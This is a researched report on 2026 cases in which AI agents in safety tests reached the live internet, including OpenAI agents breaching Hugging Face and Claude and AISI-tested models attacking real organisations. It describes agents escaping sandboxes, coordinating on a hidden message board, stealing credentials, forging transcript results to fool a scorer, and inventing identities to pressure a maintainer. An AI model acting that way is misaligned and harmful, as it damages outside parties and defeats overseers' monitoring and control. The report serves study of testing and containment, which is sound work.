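None of these proposals, as described, would require a developer or the government to run tests on isolated computers. The Senate draft is closest to a public testing programme, because government auditors would examine the products themselves. The Frontier Act could lead to isolated testing if officials required assessors to have a secure site to get a licence. The Kill Switch Act concerns what happens after a failure. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.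 This power resembles Guillotine's stricter levels more than its container.

Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their own bill. In 2025 they had proposed a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy that would include classified tests. That would give the government a much firmer role than the June order does, though classified tests are not necessarily air-gapped.

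Campaigners have not made isolation a central demand in Congress either. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory, transparent and independent evaluations. They cite models escaping human oversight but do not specify what kind of facility models should be tested in. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but it does not prescribe an isolated site.

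Reuters said the Senate draft was unlikely to pass because Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough. The November elections changed the prospects somewhat. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Bills that have not passed by the start of January will lapse, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and the president can still veto them.

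### Secret or published results

There are good reasons to keep some of this testing secret. Once a benchmark's questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or because they turn up in text from the web, and the scores become much less informative. Attackers can also use detailed results to choose a model and the kinds of software to target. Companies also worry about their trade secrets. Ball and Frazier, who favour openness about the tests, warn that developers will not take part if they decide that "cooperation invites leakage".

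Secrecy also keeps anyone outside the process from catching mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published in October, points out that the NSA's director has a leading role both in setting the standard and in deciding whether a model meets it. If the benchmark is too easy or the testers fail to draw out the model's full capabilities, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the public would hear nothing until it caused harm.

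The Federation does not want the benchmark published. It proposes bringing in the Defense Department's federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, since they already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order gives none.

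This would add a competent second opinion at fairly low cost. It would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centres. An assessor that found the NSA's benchmark badly designed would be criticising its own sponsor, and most people could not read its report.

Ball and Frazier's scheme relies on objective, publicly disclosed evaluations. A company would know beforehand what CAISI planned to measure, and outsiders could debate whether it was the right thing. Disclosed tests are easier to train for, so they would need to be replaced often. The five senators argued for public rules on commercial grounds, saying that customers who cannot predict when the US government will cut off a model may turn to Chinese ones. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated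 Press that officials should explain such important decisions in public.

Private evaluators are not a substitute for government testing. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit these firms' access and stop using them. A company that dislikes one firm's evaluation can find another firm, which it can't do when the evaluator is the government.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, showed in November that a tester can publish part of the evidence. In the spring it had covertly tested four commercial models on planning attacks. It reported that its user got past every model's safeguards and that outside experts judged the results viable, but it withheld the prompts, the plans' details and which model produced which results. Withholding the names also protected the companies and left customers unable to compare them. The GAO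 tested products that anyone could already use and had no unreleased weights to protect, so a report on a classified test would have to leave out more.

Still, much of what outsiders need to know about a test has little value to an attacker. Without revealing any benchmark questions, the government could say how many days it had the model, whether the developer had removed the safeguards, whether the testers had the weights, and whether any cable connected the machine to an outside network. By December 2026 it had disclosed none of these details for any test under the June order.

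## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face from an OpenAI test environment

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted a set of hacking tests that it had paused for repairs. By 13 July, AI agents from those tests had broken into the computers that run Hugging Face's public service. OpenAI published its account on 26 August in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR worked on it with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

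### The test and its connection to the internet

OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark. Each task gives the agent one software flaw to attack, and the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got into the target program. The instructions allowed the agent to use only that flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way.

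METR estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it. OpenAI ran both models without classifiers, as is usual in elicitation, and without the product instructions and automatic reviewer that restrain its models in public use.

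Each agent's commands ran in a separate sandbox. OpenAI intended its network rules to keep the agents off the internet and, in these tests, away from one another. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a commercial package service it hosted on its own network. Artifactory downloaded software from the internet and passed it on, so the agents never had to contact a public site directly.

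The test environment was never air-gapped, because the agents' machines were physically connected to the internet through a package service, and only software restricted what could pass through. Every agent could send requests to the service, so an agent that found a way to misuse it had a route out. OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" on 21 July, but conceded in August that its ban on direct internet access had "proved insufficient".

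### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began in training, two months before the breach. On 8 May OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on Google Drive files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get the files through the package service, failed, and left a file there. On 12 May another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and started writing their own. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, partly with the help of information in these notes. Agents had been exchanging notes for about two weeks before any of them reached the internet, in breach of the 2016 specification's rule against contact between tests.

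The leak probably also affected what the model learned. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, so a shortcut that works tends to become more common. OpenAI trained the research model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that the agents had probed their surroundings more often as the run went on.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

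| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
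| 5 July | Heavy use by agents had crashed the package service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the known flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

### From the restart to the breach

The early July repairs kept agents off the internet for only a few hours after testing resumed. The first agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and according to OpenAI's event log, an agent reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about but left the package service connected to the internet, and the agents found other flaws in the service.

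By that evening they had also set up a new message board. On 9 July, agents took over a sandbox a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. On 10 July, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the web and shared them with the others. The following day, agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running commands on its servers. Within 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

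According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some private data and the credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems, including its messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on the company's site.

In late July, OpenAI reported that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other outside services, using exposed credentials. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. Modal confirmed that the agents had compromised the customer's application but not Modal's own platform. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

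Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, largely with its own AI tools. It shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company still did not know which model was responsible at that point. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was at risk.

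At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert about a different attack led OpenAI to the source of the Hugging Face breach. Agents, some of them running on another unreleased model, had attacked OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. While investigating this, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and that OpenAI then realised its own models were the attackers.

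### What METR counted

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR saw date from 7 July or later.

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the main message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of longer files. Once reassembled, the entries came to roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand items that METR could not sort with confidence. The figure of more than 70,000 messages and files comes from this count.

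OpenAI got the figure of about 1,200 agents by searching its ExploitGym transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, for mentions of the message board's location. The search found 1,196 agents, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

METR estimates that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. This number is less certain than the others because it depends on an AI model's judgement. The model read all the transcripts and flagged any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly served the attack. Searching the web for exposed credentials counted, so the 700 include agents that never broke into anything.

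To check for missing records, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It traced 93 to the exact action and nearly all the rest to a likely author. It therefore thinks it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

### Why the agents attacked

In July, OpenAI thought the models had been trying to get the answers to the test. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. METR agrees that the agents were trying to pass the test, but thinks most were looking for something other than the answers.

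Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they obtained the flag. They therefore looked for a way to deceive the scorer, and thought Hugging Face's systems might hold information about how it worked.

The evidence for this motive is reasonable but not conclusive. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives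 were often hard to tell apart.

The effort was also unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. This is close to the Super Mario example in the 2016 container paper. Keeping the answers off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack, since the agents went looking for information about the scorer.

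Many agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but few held back. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

### What OpenAI recorded, watched and understood

OpenAI had recorded most of what happened. METR could not have reconstructed the attack without the agents' commands and written reasoning, which OpenAI had kept. But the transcripts did not show when individual actions took place, so the investigators estimated the times from clues such as the clock on a web page. Some sandboxes had reset during the tests, erasing part of the record. The copy of the message board existed only because the agents had chosen to write on a service that stored everything.

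The agents also developed a way to make a transcript show a false result for a command, in order to deceive the scorer they imagined. METR found false results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of them. All were small, obvious trials, but a careful forgery would have been harder to detect. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. It may be referring to different logs, but neither account explains the discrepancy. Keeping logs out of the model's reach, as in Guillotine, would prevent such tampering.

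OpenAI recorded much more than it monitored. Its security tools checked for suspicious network and account activity, and they raised alerts. It also had AI monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had mainly used them on its staff's coding agents and not on research tests. The agents were very open in their reasoning about what they were doing. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is believable, but METR did not check it, and OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident.

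A monitor also achieves little if nobody acts on what it detects. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and knew about the message board, but the test continued. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes this failure in incident response. That explanation fits the weeks before the breach well, since pausing the tests in June until someone understood the message board would probably have prevented the attack. But relying on a quick response alone would be risky, because on 19 July the agents took over a cluster in the hours between the alert and the shutdown.

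OpenAI understood the scale of the agents' cooperation only afterwards. Even then, people could not read all the evidence because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. METR caught several errors in the model's analysis, expects there are others, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it.

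METR also could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. It did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It could not explain why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The attack might have gone further if they had kept running. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published version, but METR states that the text notes any removal important to the conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

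### Would an air gap have held?

The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes roughly the view that OpenAI built the isolation badly, and considers the main lessons old ones, such as isolating any machine that executes code. ExploitGym uses a fixed set of programs, so testers could find out beforehand which software packages the agents are likely to need and load them onto a disconnected server. If OpenAI had done this, the agents could not have used the flaws in the package service to reach Modal or Hugging Face, because the test network would have had no outside connection.

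OpenAI's response gives this reading some support. The company removed the package service from the research environment, although it said the stricter controls would slow its research.

An air gap would have done much less to prevent the rest of the incident, as the container papers had warned. It would have kept the harm within OpenAI, but the agents could have used a disconnected package service as a message board just as easily, and they could still have falsified their transcripts.

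The other reading is that any environment useful for such tests will need links of this kind. OpenAI says it had to balance security against usefulness, because some of its work required software packages or web pages. If a package is missing, a capable agent may fail a task, and the tester will underestimate the agent. Missing material can also provoke the behaviour testers fear, as it did in May, when agents that lacked a file began to look for ways around their restrictions. OpenAI adds that it can't ensure every task is solvable as intended, because its training runs are too large.

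These are good reasons to supply a test environment well, but they don't show that it needs a live connection. Staff can carry software in on a disk, and an agent can't use that disk to send a request to Hugging Face and read the reply a moment later. The July attack consisted of thousands of such exchanges over several days. A true air gap therefore looks practical for a test like ExploitGym, and would very probably have prevented the breach. The case for keeping some connection is stronger for training and for tests of how well an agent uses the live web.

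A disconnected facility would also have to deal with impossible tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The operator could remove such tasks where it can identify them, and let agents report a task as impossible without counting the report as a failure.

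## Tests that reached the live internet at Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute

OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach Hugging Face. In other tests that came to light in 2026, models had live internet access because someone had left a connection open by mistake or provided one on purpose. Anthropic was the first to disclose such tests, after it began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its breach.

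### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. All six were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine. Irregular, a contractor that builds and helps run such tests, supplied the environment.

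The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but its machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the environment's setup. The instructions also did not limit where the model could look for the flag. As is usual in elicitation, Anthropic had left off the classifiers and monitoring that it applies to released models, although the models still had their safety training.

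Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began, identified the three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that its first search had missed. The connection had therefore been open, at least at times, for about six months before anyone noticed. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion.

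| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
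| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and entered a security company's systems | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program monitoring it live would have had plenty of time to intervene.

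Anthropic had missed the January case because it had relied on AI agents to search the records so that it could disclose quickly. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. In September Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

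This result is reassuring about serious break-ins, but it depends on a Claude model judging other Claude models correctly. Anthropic also tested a monitor that checks models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. The large scan caught that incident, but by then Anthropic already knew what the incident looked like.

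### Did the models believe the instructions?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had been told that nothing around them was real, and they mostly repeated this in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote.

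The new evidence came mainly from rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered information. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system from the same results. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

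Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, went on attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Accurate instructions would therefore have helped with some models but perhaps done little for Mythos 5. Closing the connection would have worked for all of them, as long as none tried to break out. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is very likely right, since the models used a route that was already open. It is less certain that the same models would have stayed behind a closed but imperfect barrier. In simulations Anthropic built afterwards, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to leave its sandbox or attack outsiders. It took a severely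 harmful action in about 80% of the runs modelled on its own incident, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### New rules for outside testers

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had been hardening its own systems since April and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

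Anthropic paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models by outside testers, then resumed them under new rules. By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester also confirms beforehand that the task can be solved and has the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. During the run, a monitor compares the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic with the permitted scope and ends the test if the model goes beyond it.

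The rules also change how testers word their instructions. They should write "You should not access the internet", which applies whether or not there is a connection, instead of "You do not have internet access". If a connection has been left open, the second wording is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

Under these rules, the test machines still connect to the API on Anthropic's servers but to nothing else outside, so they are not air-gapped. An outside tester could remove that connection only by holding a copy of the model's weights, which would create the risk of theft that secure rooms are meant to avoid.

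### One contractor, several developers

Irregular was also the contractor in cases at Meta and Google. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* repeats the publication's earlier summary of the summer's events, "three breaches, three labs, one vendor", and mentions that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. It concludes that the problem lies in the evaluation supply chain and not in four separate model failures. It is right about the supply chain but goes too far in ruling out model failures, since Anthropic's reruns found that Mythos 5 would attack even when it had good reason to think the target was real.

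Safety tests provide less assurance when developers share a contractor. Three developers might each report that their models behaved safely in testing. If each had built its own environment, a configuration error at one would give little reason to doubt the others, and the three reports would support each other to some extent. If all three used the same contractor's environment, one error could affect every report, and a regulator who appeared to have three pieces of evidence might have only one.

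The arrangement also makes it unclear who has to check the test environment for internet access. A developer may assume that a specialist contractor has sealed the environment, while the contractor may assume that the developer wanted the connection or has accounted for it. In Anthropic's case, neither checked every route to the internet beforehand, and both could have read the logs more carefully.

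Concentration has some advantages. A contractor with several customers can repair its environment once for all of them, and it may notice patterns that no single developer would. Small developers would probably build something worse on their own. But these benefits depend on the contractor telling all its customers about a fault as soon as one finds it, and on someone else inspecting its environments. Government testers could inspect them without favouring any developer, provided they had not bought the same environment.

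### The UK institute's 122 runs

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an exercise that compared an existing cyber range, a simulated network for an agent to attack, with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately gave the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

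In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant for other AI systems. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up.

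AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour, but the alarm had come from general security tools three days after the behaviour began. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself.

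AISI stresses that no model escaped, and Scientific American reports the same. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, whereas an air gap mainly protects outsiders, who had no comparable protection.

AISI says the agents behaved this way partly because nobody had told them to leave real people alone, and partly because faulty instructions in some runs led them to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But in other runs, agents acted the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. On the day AISI published its findings, a second independent tester also reported incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic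 models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Why the two counts are not comparable rates

Comparing how often AISI's and Anthropic's agents seem to have misbehaved is meaningless. AISI's rate was 8.2% (ten runs in 122), almost 4,000 times Anthropic's rate of about 0.002% (three incidents in 141,006 runs).

The biggest problem with comparing the two rates is that their denominators differ. All of AISI's runs had an open internet connection, while Anthropic's total counts runs in which a model could have obtained one. The July disclosure does not give the number that were actually online. If only 1,000 were, the six runs with break-ins would be 0.6% of them, and if only 100 were, the rate would be 6%, close to AISI's figure.

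The numerators aren't comparable either. Anthropic's three incidents took place in six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company four times, while AISI's figure of ten is a count of runs. Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system. AISI counted any action outside the permitted scope, including failed attempts, and the most serious actions it counted did fail. AISI's count would be much lower if it included only unauthorised access to real systems, and Anthropic's would probably be higher if it included every out-of-scope action.

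The overall rate also depends heavily on which models were tested. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), while the other five models did so in none of their 44. With fewer Mythos 5 runs, the overall rate would have been lower even with no change in any model's behaviour. The 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 oversteps in general. It comes from one exercise with a partly faulty task, and the nine runs were not independent because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

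### The false police tip and other findings of October

After the September report, Anthropic kept searching for milder cases, including some in tests unrelated to hacking. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, sorts them into four categories. Models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on their web tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents.

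Most of the incidents involved a model working around an obstacle, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. One model ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool and completed its calculations by running commands on the university's server. Another had instructions to stop before the last step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected a confirmation page.

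The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On 18 July it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was an appeal for information about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model filled in the police tip form, writing that the sender remembered someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but did not cover forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

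The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

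The delay arose because a web form filled in once looks like ordinary use, whereas the agent traffic that set off AISI's alarm looked suspicious. To notice the form submission, someone has to read the transcript and recognise that the form was real. Incident-reporting laws would not have shortened those 72 days because, as The Next Web points out, the duty to report begins only once a company knows about an incident.

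The tip is also evidence that models without strong hacking abilities may need isolation. Haiku 4.5 could mislead the police simply because it could submit text to a real website. It did not exploit a flaw or get past a barrier.

### Taking all internal evaluations offline

Anthropic had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. On 9 October it extended the ban to all internal evaluations. It dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and restricted how Claude can use tools such as the one that fetches web pages. The decision most directly affects public benchmarks for web search, which developers use to compare their models, because these benchmarks normally run on the live internet.

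The ban does not cover ordinary internal use. In one of the October cases, a researcher at the company was using Mythos 5 for everyday work when it reached fee-restricted data on a state agency's website. For such use, Anthropic relies on new tools that detect and block such behaviour. It also plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger isolation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. The Tribune adds that Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that reward models for getting around the limits on their tools.

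Anthropic will restore live access once it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch behaviour of this kind. So far it has tested the new blocking tools on the cases in the report, and they stopped every one. This is weak evidence of reliability, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. A better test would use behaviour that the tools' builders had not seen and measure how often the tools interrupt harmless work.

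Anthropic currently decides for itself when it has met the condition. In TechCrunch's report, Conrad Stosz called for independent verification. The case for it is strong, since Anthropic believed for months that its environments were sealed, and its first search then missed an incident. Anthropic has at least accepted outside scrutiny of the four hacking incidents. In September it signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. An outside evaluator could also judge whether the blocking tools are ready, using test cases that Anthropic doesn't see until afterwards.

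Sydney Von Arx pointed out in the same report that the ban makes models less useful, because they lose access to the internet. For evaluations, this matters most when the test measures how well a model uses the web. A developer can substitute stored pages, or a larger replica of the web like the one OpenAI uses, but these do not change as the live web does, and a missing page can cause the same trouble as a missing software package did at OpenAI. Many of the cases in the October report began with tasks that were impossible or unclear.

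## OpenAI's offline training and test environment, and the dispute over a full air gap

OpenAI began rebuilding its research systems in July 2026, more than two months before Anthropic took all its internal evaluations offline. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. The company described the new environment in posts on 18 August, 23 October and 18 November. Its frontier models now train without live internet access, but the cluster keeps a few links to outside networks, and specialists disagree about whether OpenAI should remove those links too.

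### One failure must not be enough

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August post, attributes the work to the breach and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk policy. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it put its largest planned run on hold. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, often by running code, and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach alone.

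The August rules require stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes and for software that an attacker could take over through a model's output. OpenAI also requires the network as a whole to be designed so that an agent can't reach the internet or other internal networks by compromising just one program or support service.

The package service would have failed this condition in July, because an agent that took control of it faced no further barrier. Under the August rule, such an agent should still face at least one more barrier. OpenAI had concluded from the breach that its controls must also be independent of one another. Its technical report lists this lesson, and the 2017 container paper gives similar advice.

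The rule does not cover an agent that defeats two components in a row, and the July agents had shown they could combine several weaknesses. OpenAI had also only started to implement its requirements in August. Work with Astra or on hacking had to meet the strictest version, and a significant part of it stayed paused until teams moved it to the new environments. Safety research had priority in the move.

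### Three barriers and a stored web

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the November post, lists the barriers around a model during research and training. The model's commands run in a sandbox that restricts their privileges. A virtual machine separates the sandbox from the physical computer. Network and cloud controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. In August, OpenAI had instead used "sandbox" to mean the isolated virtual computer itself.

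Suppose a model writes a program that tries to send a file to an outside address. The sandbox should refuse the connection. If the program exploits a flaw in the sandbox, it still controls only a simulated computer. If it then breaks out to the real machine, the perimeter should block its traffic. The model therefore needs three separate flaws, unless it finds a service that all the barriers allow it to use and that can itself connect to the outside, as a model did in July.

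OpenAI sells agents that browse the web and use applications. To let its models practise these skills, it built what it calls an "offline world", a large indexed collection of stored web pages. According to InfoCom, it also includes simulated online environments. Agents there use a browser to open the saved pages. Engadget reports that they also keep their coding environments and tools for operating a computer, and can communicate only with other authorised agents. A form that a model fills in there reaches nobody, so a false tip like the one Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police would do no harm.

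OpenAI says the live internet is unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", so some tests may still use the real web. It intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those safeguards would be.

OpenAI wants these limits to hold even when an agent makes a sustained and skilful effort to get past them, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* quotes the minimum condition, which is that OpenAI must always be able to prevent "unauthorized, arbitrary access to the live internet". A model that can send only a few kinds of message through a support service does not have arbitrary access, because it cannot contact any site it chooses, but an air gap would block even those messages.

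### What the monitors watch

In July, OpenAI recorded most of what its agents did but watched little of it as it happened. The August post describes monitoring that works in stages. Each time the model produces a token, detectors called activation classifiers inspect its internal activity. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which become more thorough and use more computing power at each stage. The investigators examine the model's tool use, any written reasoning and the whole sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

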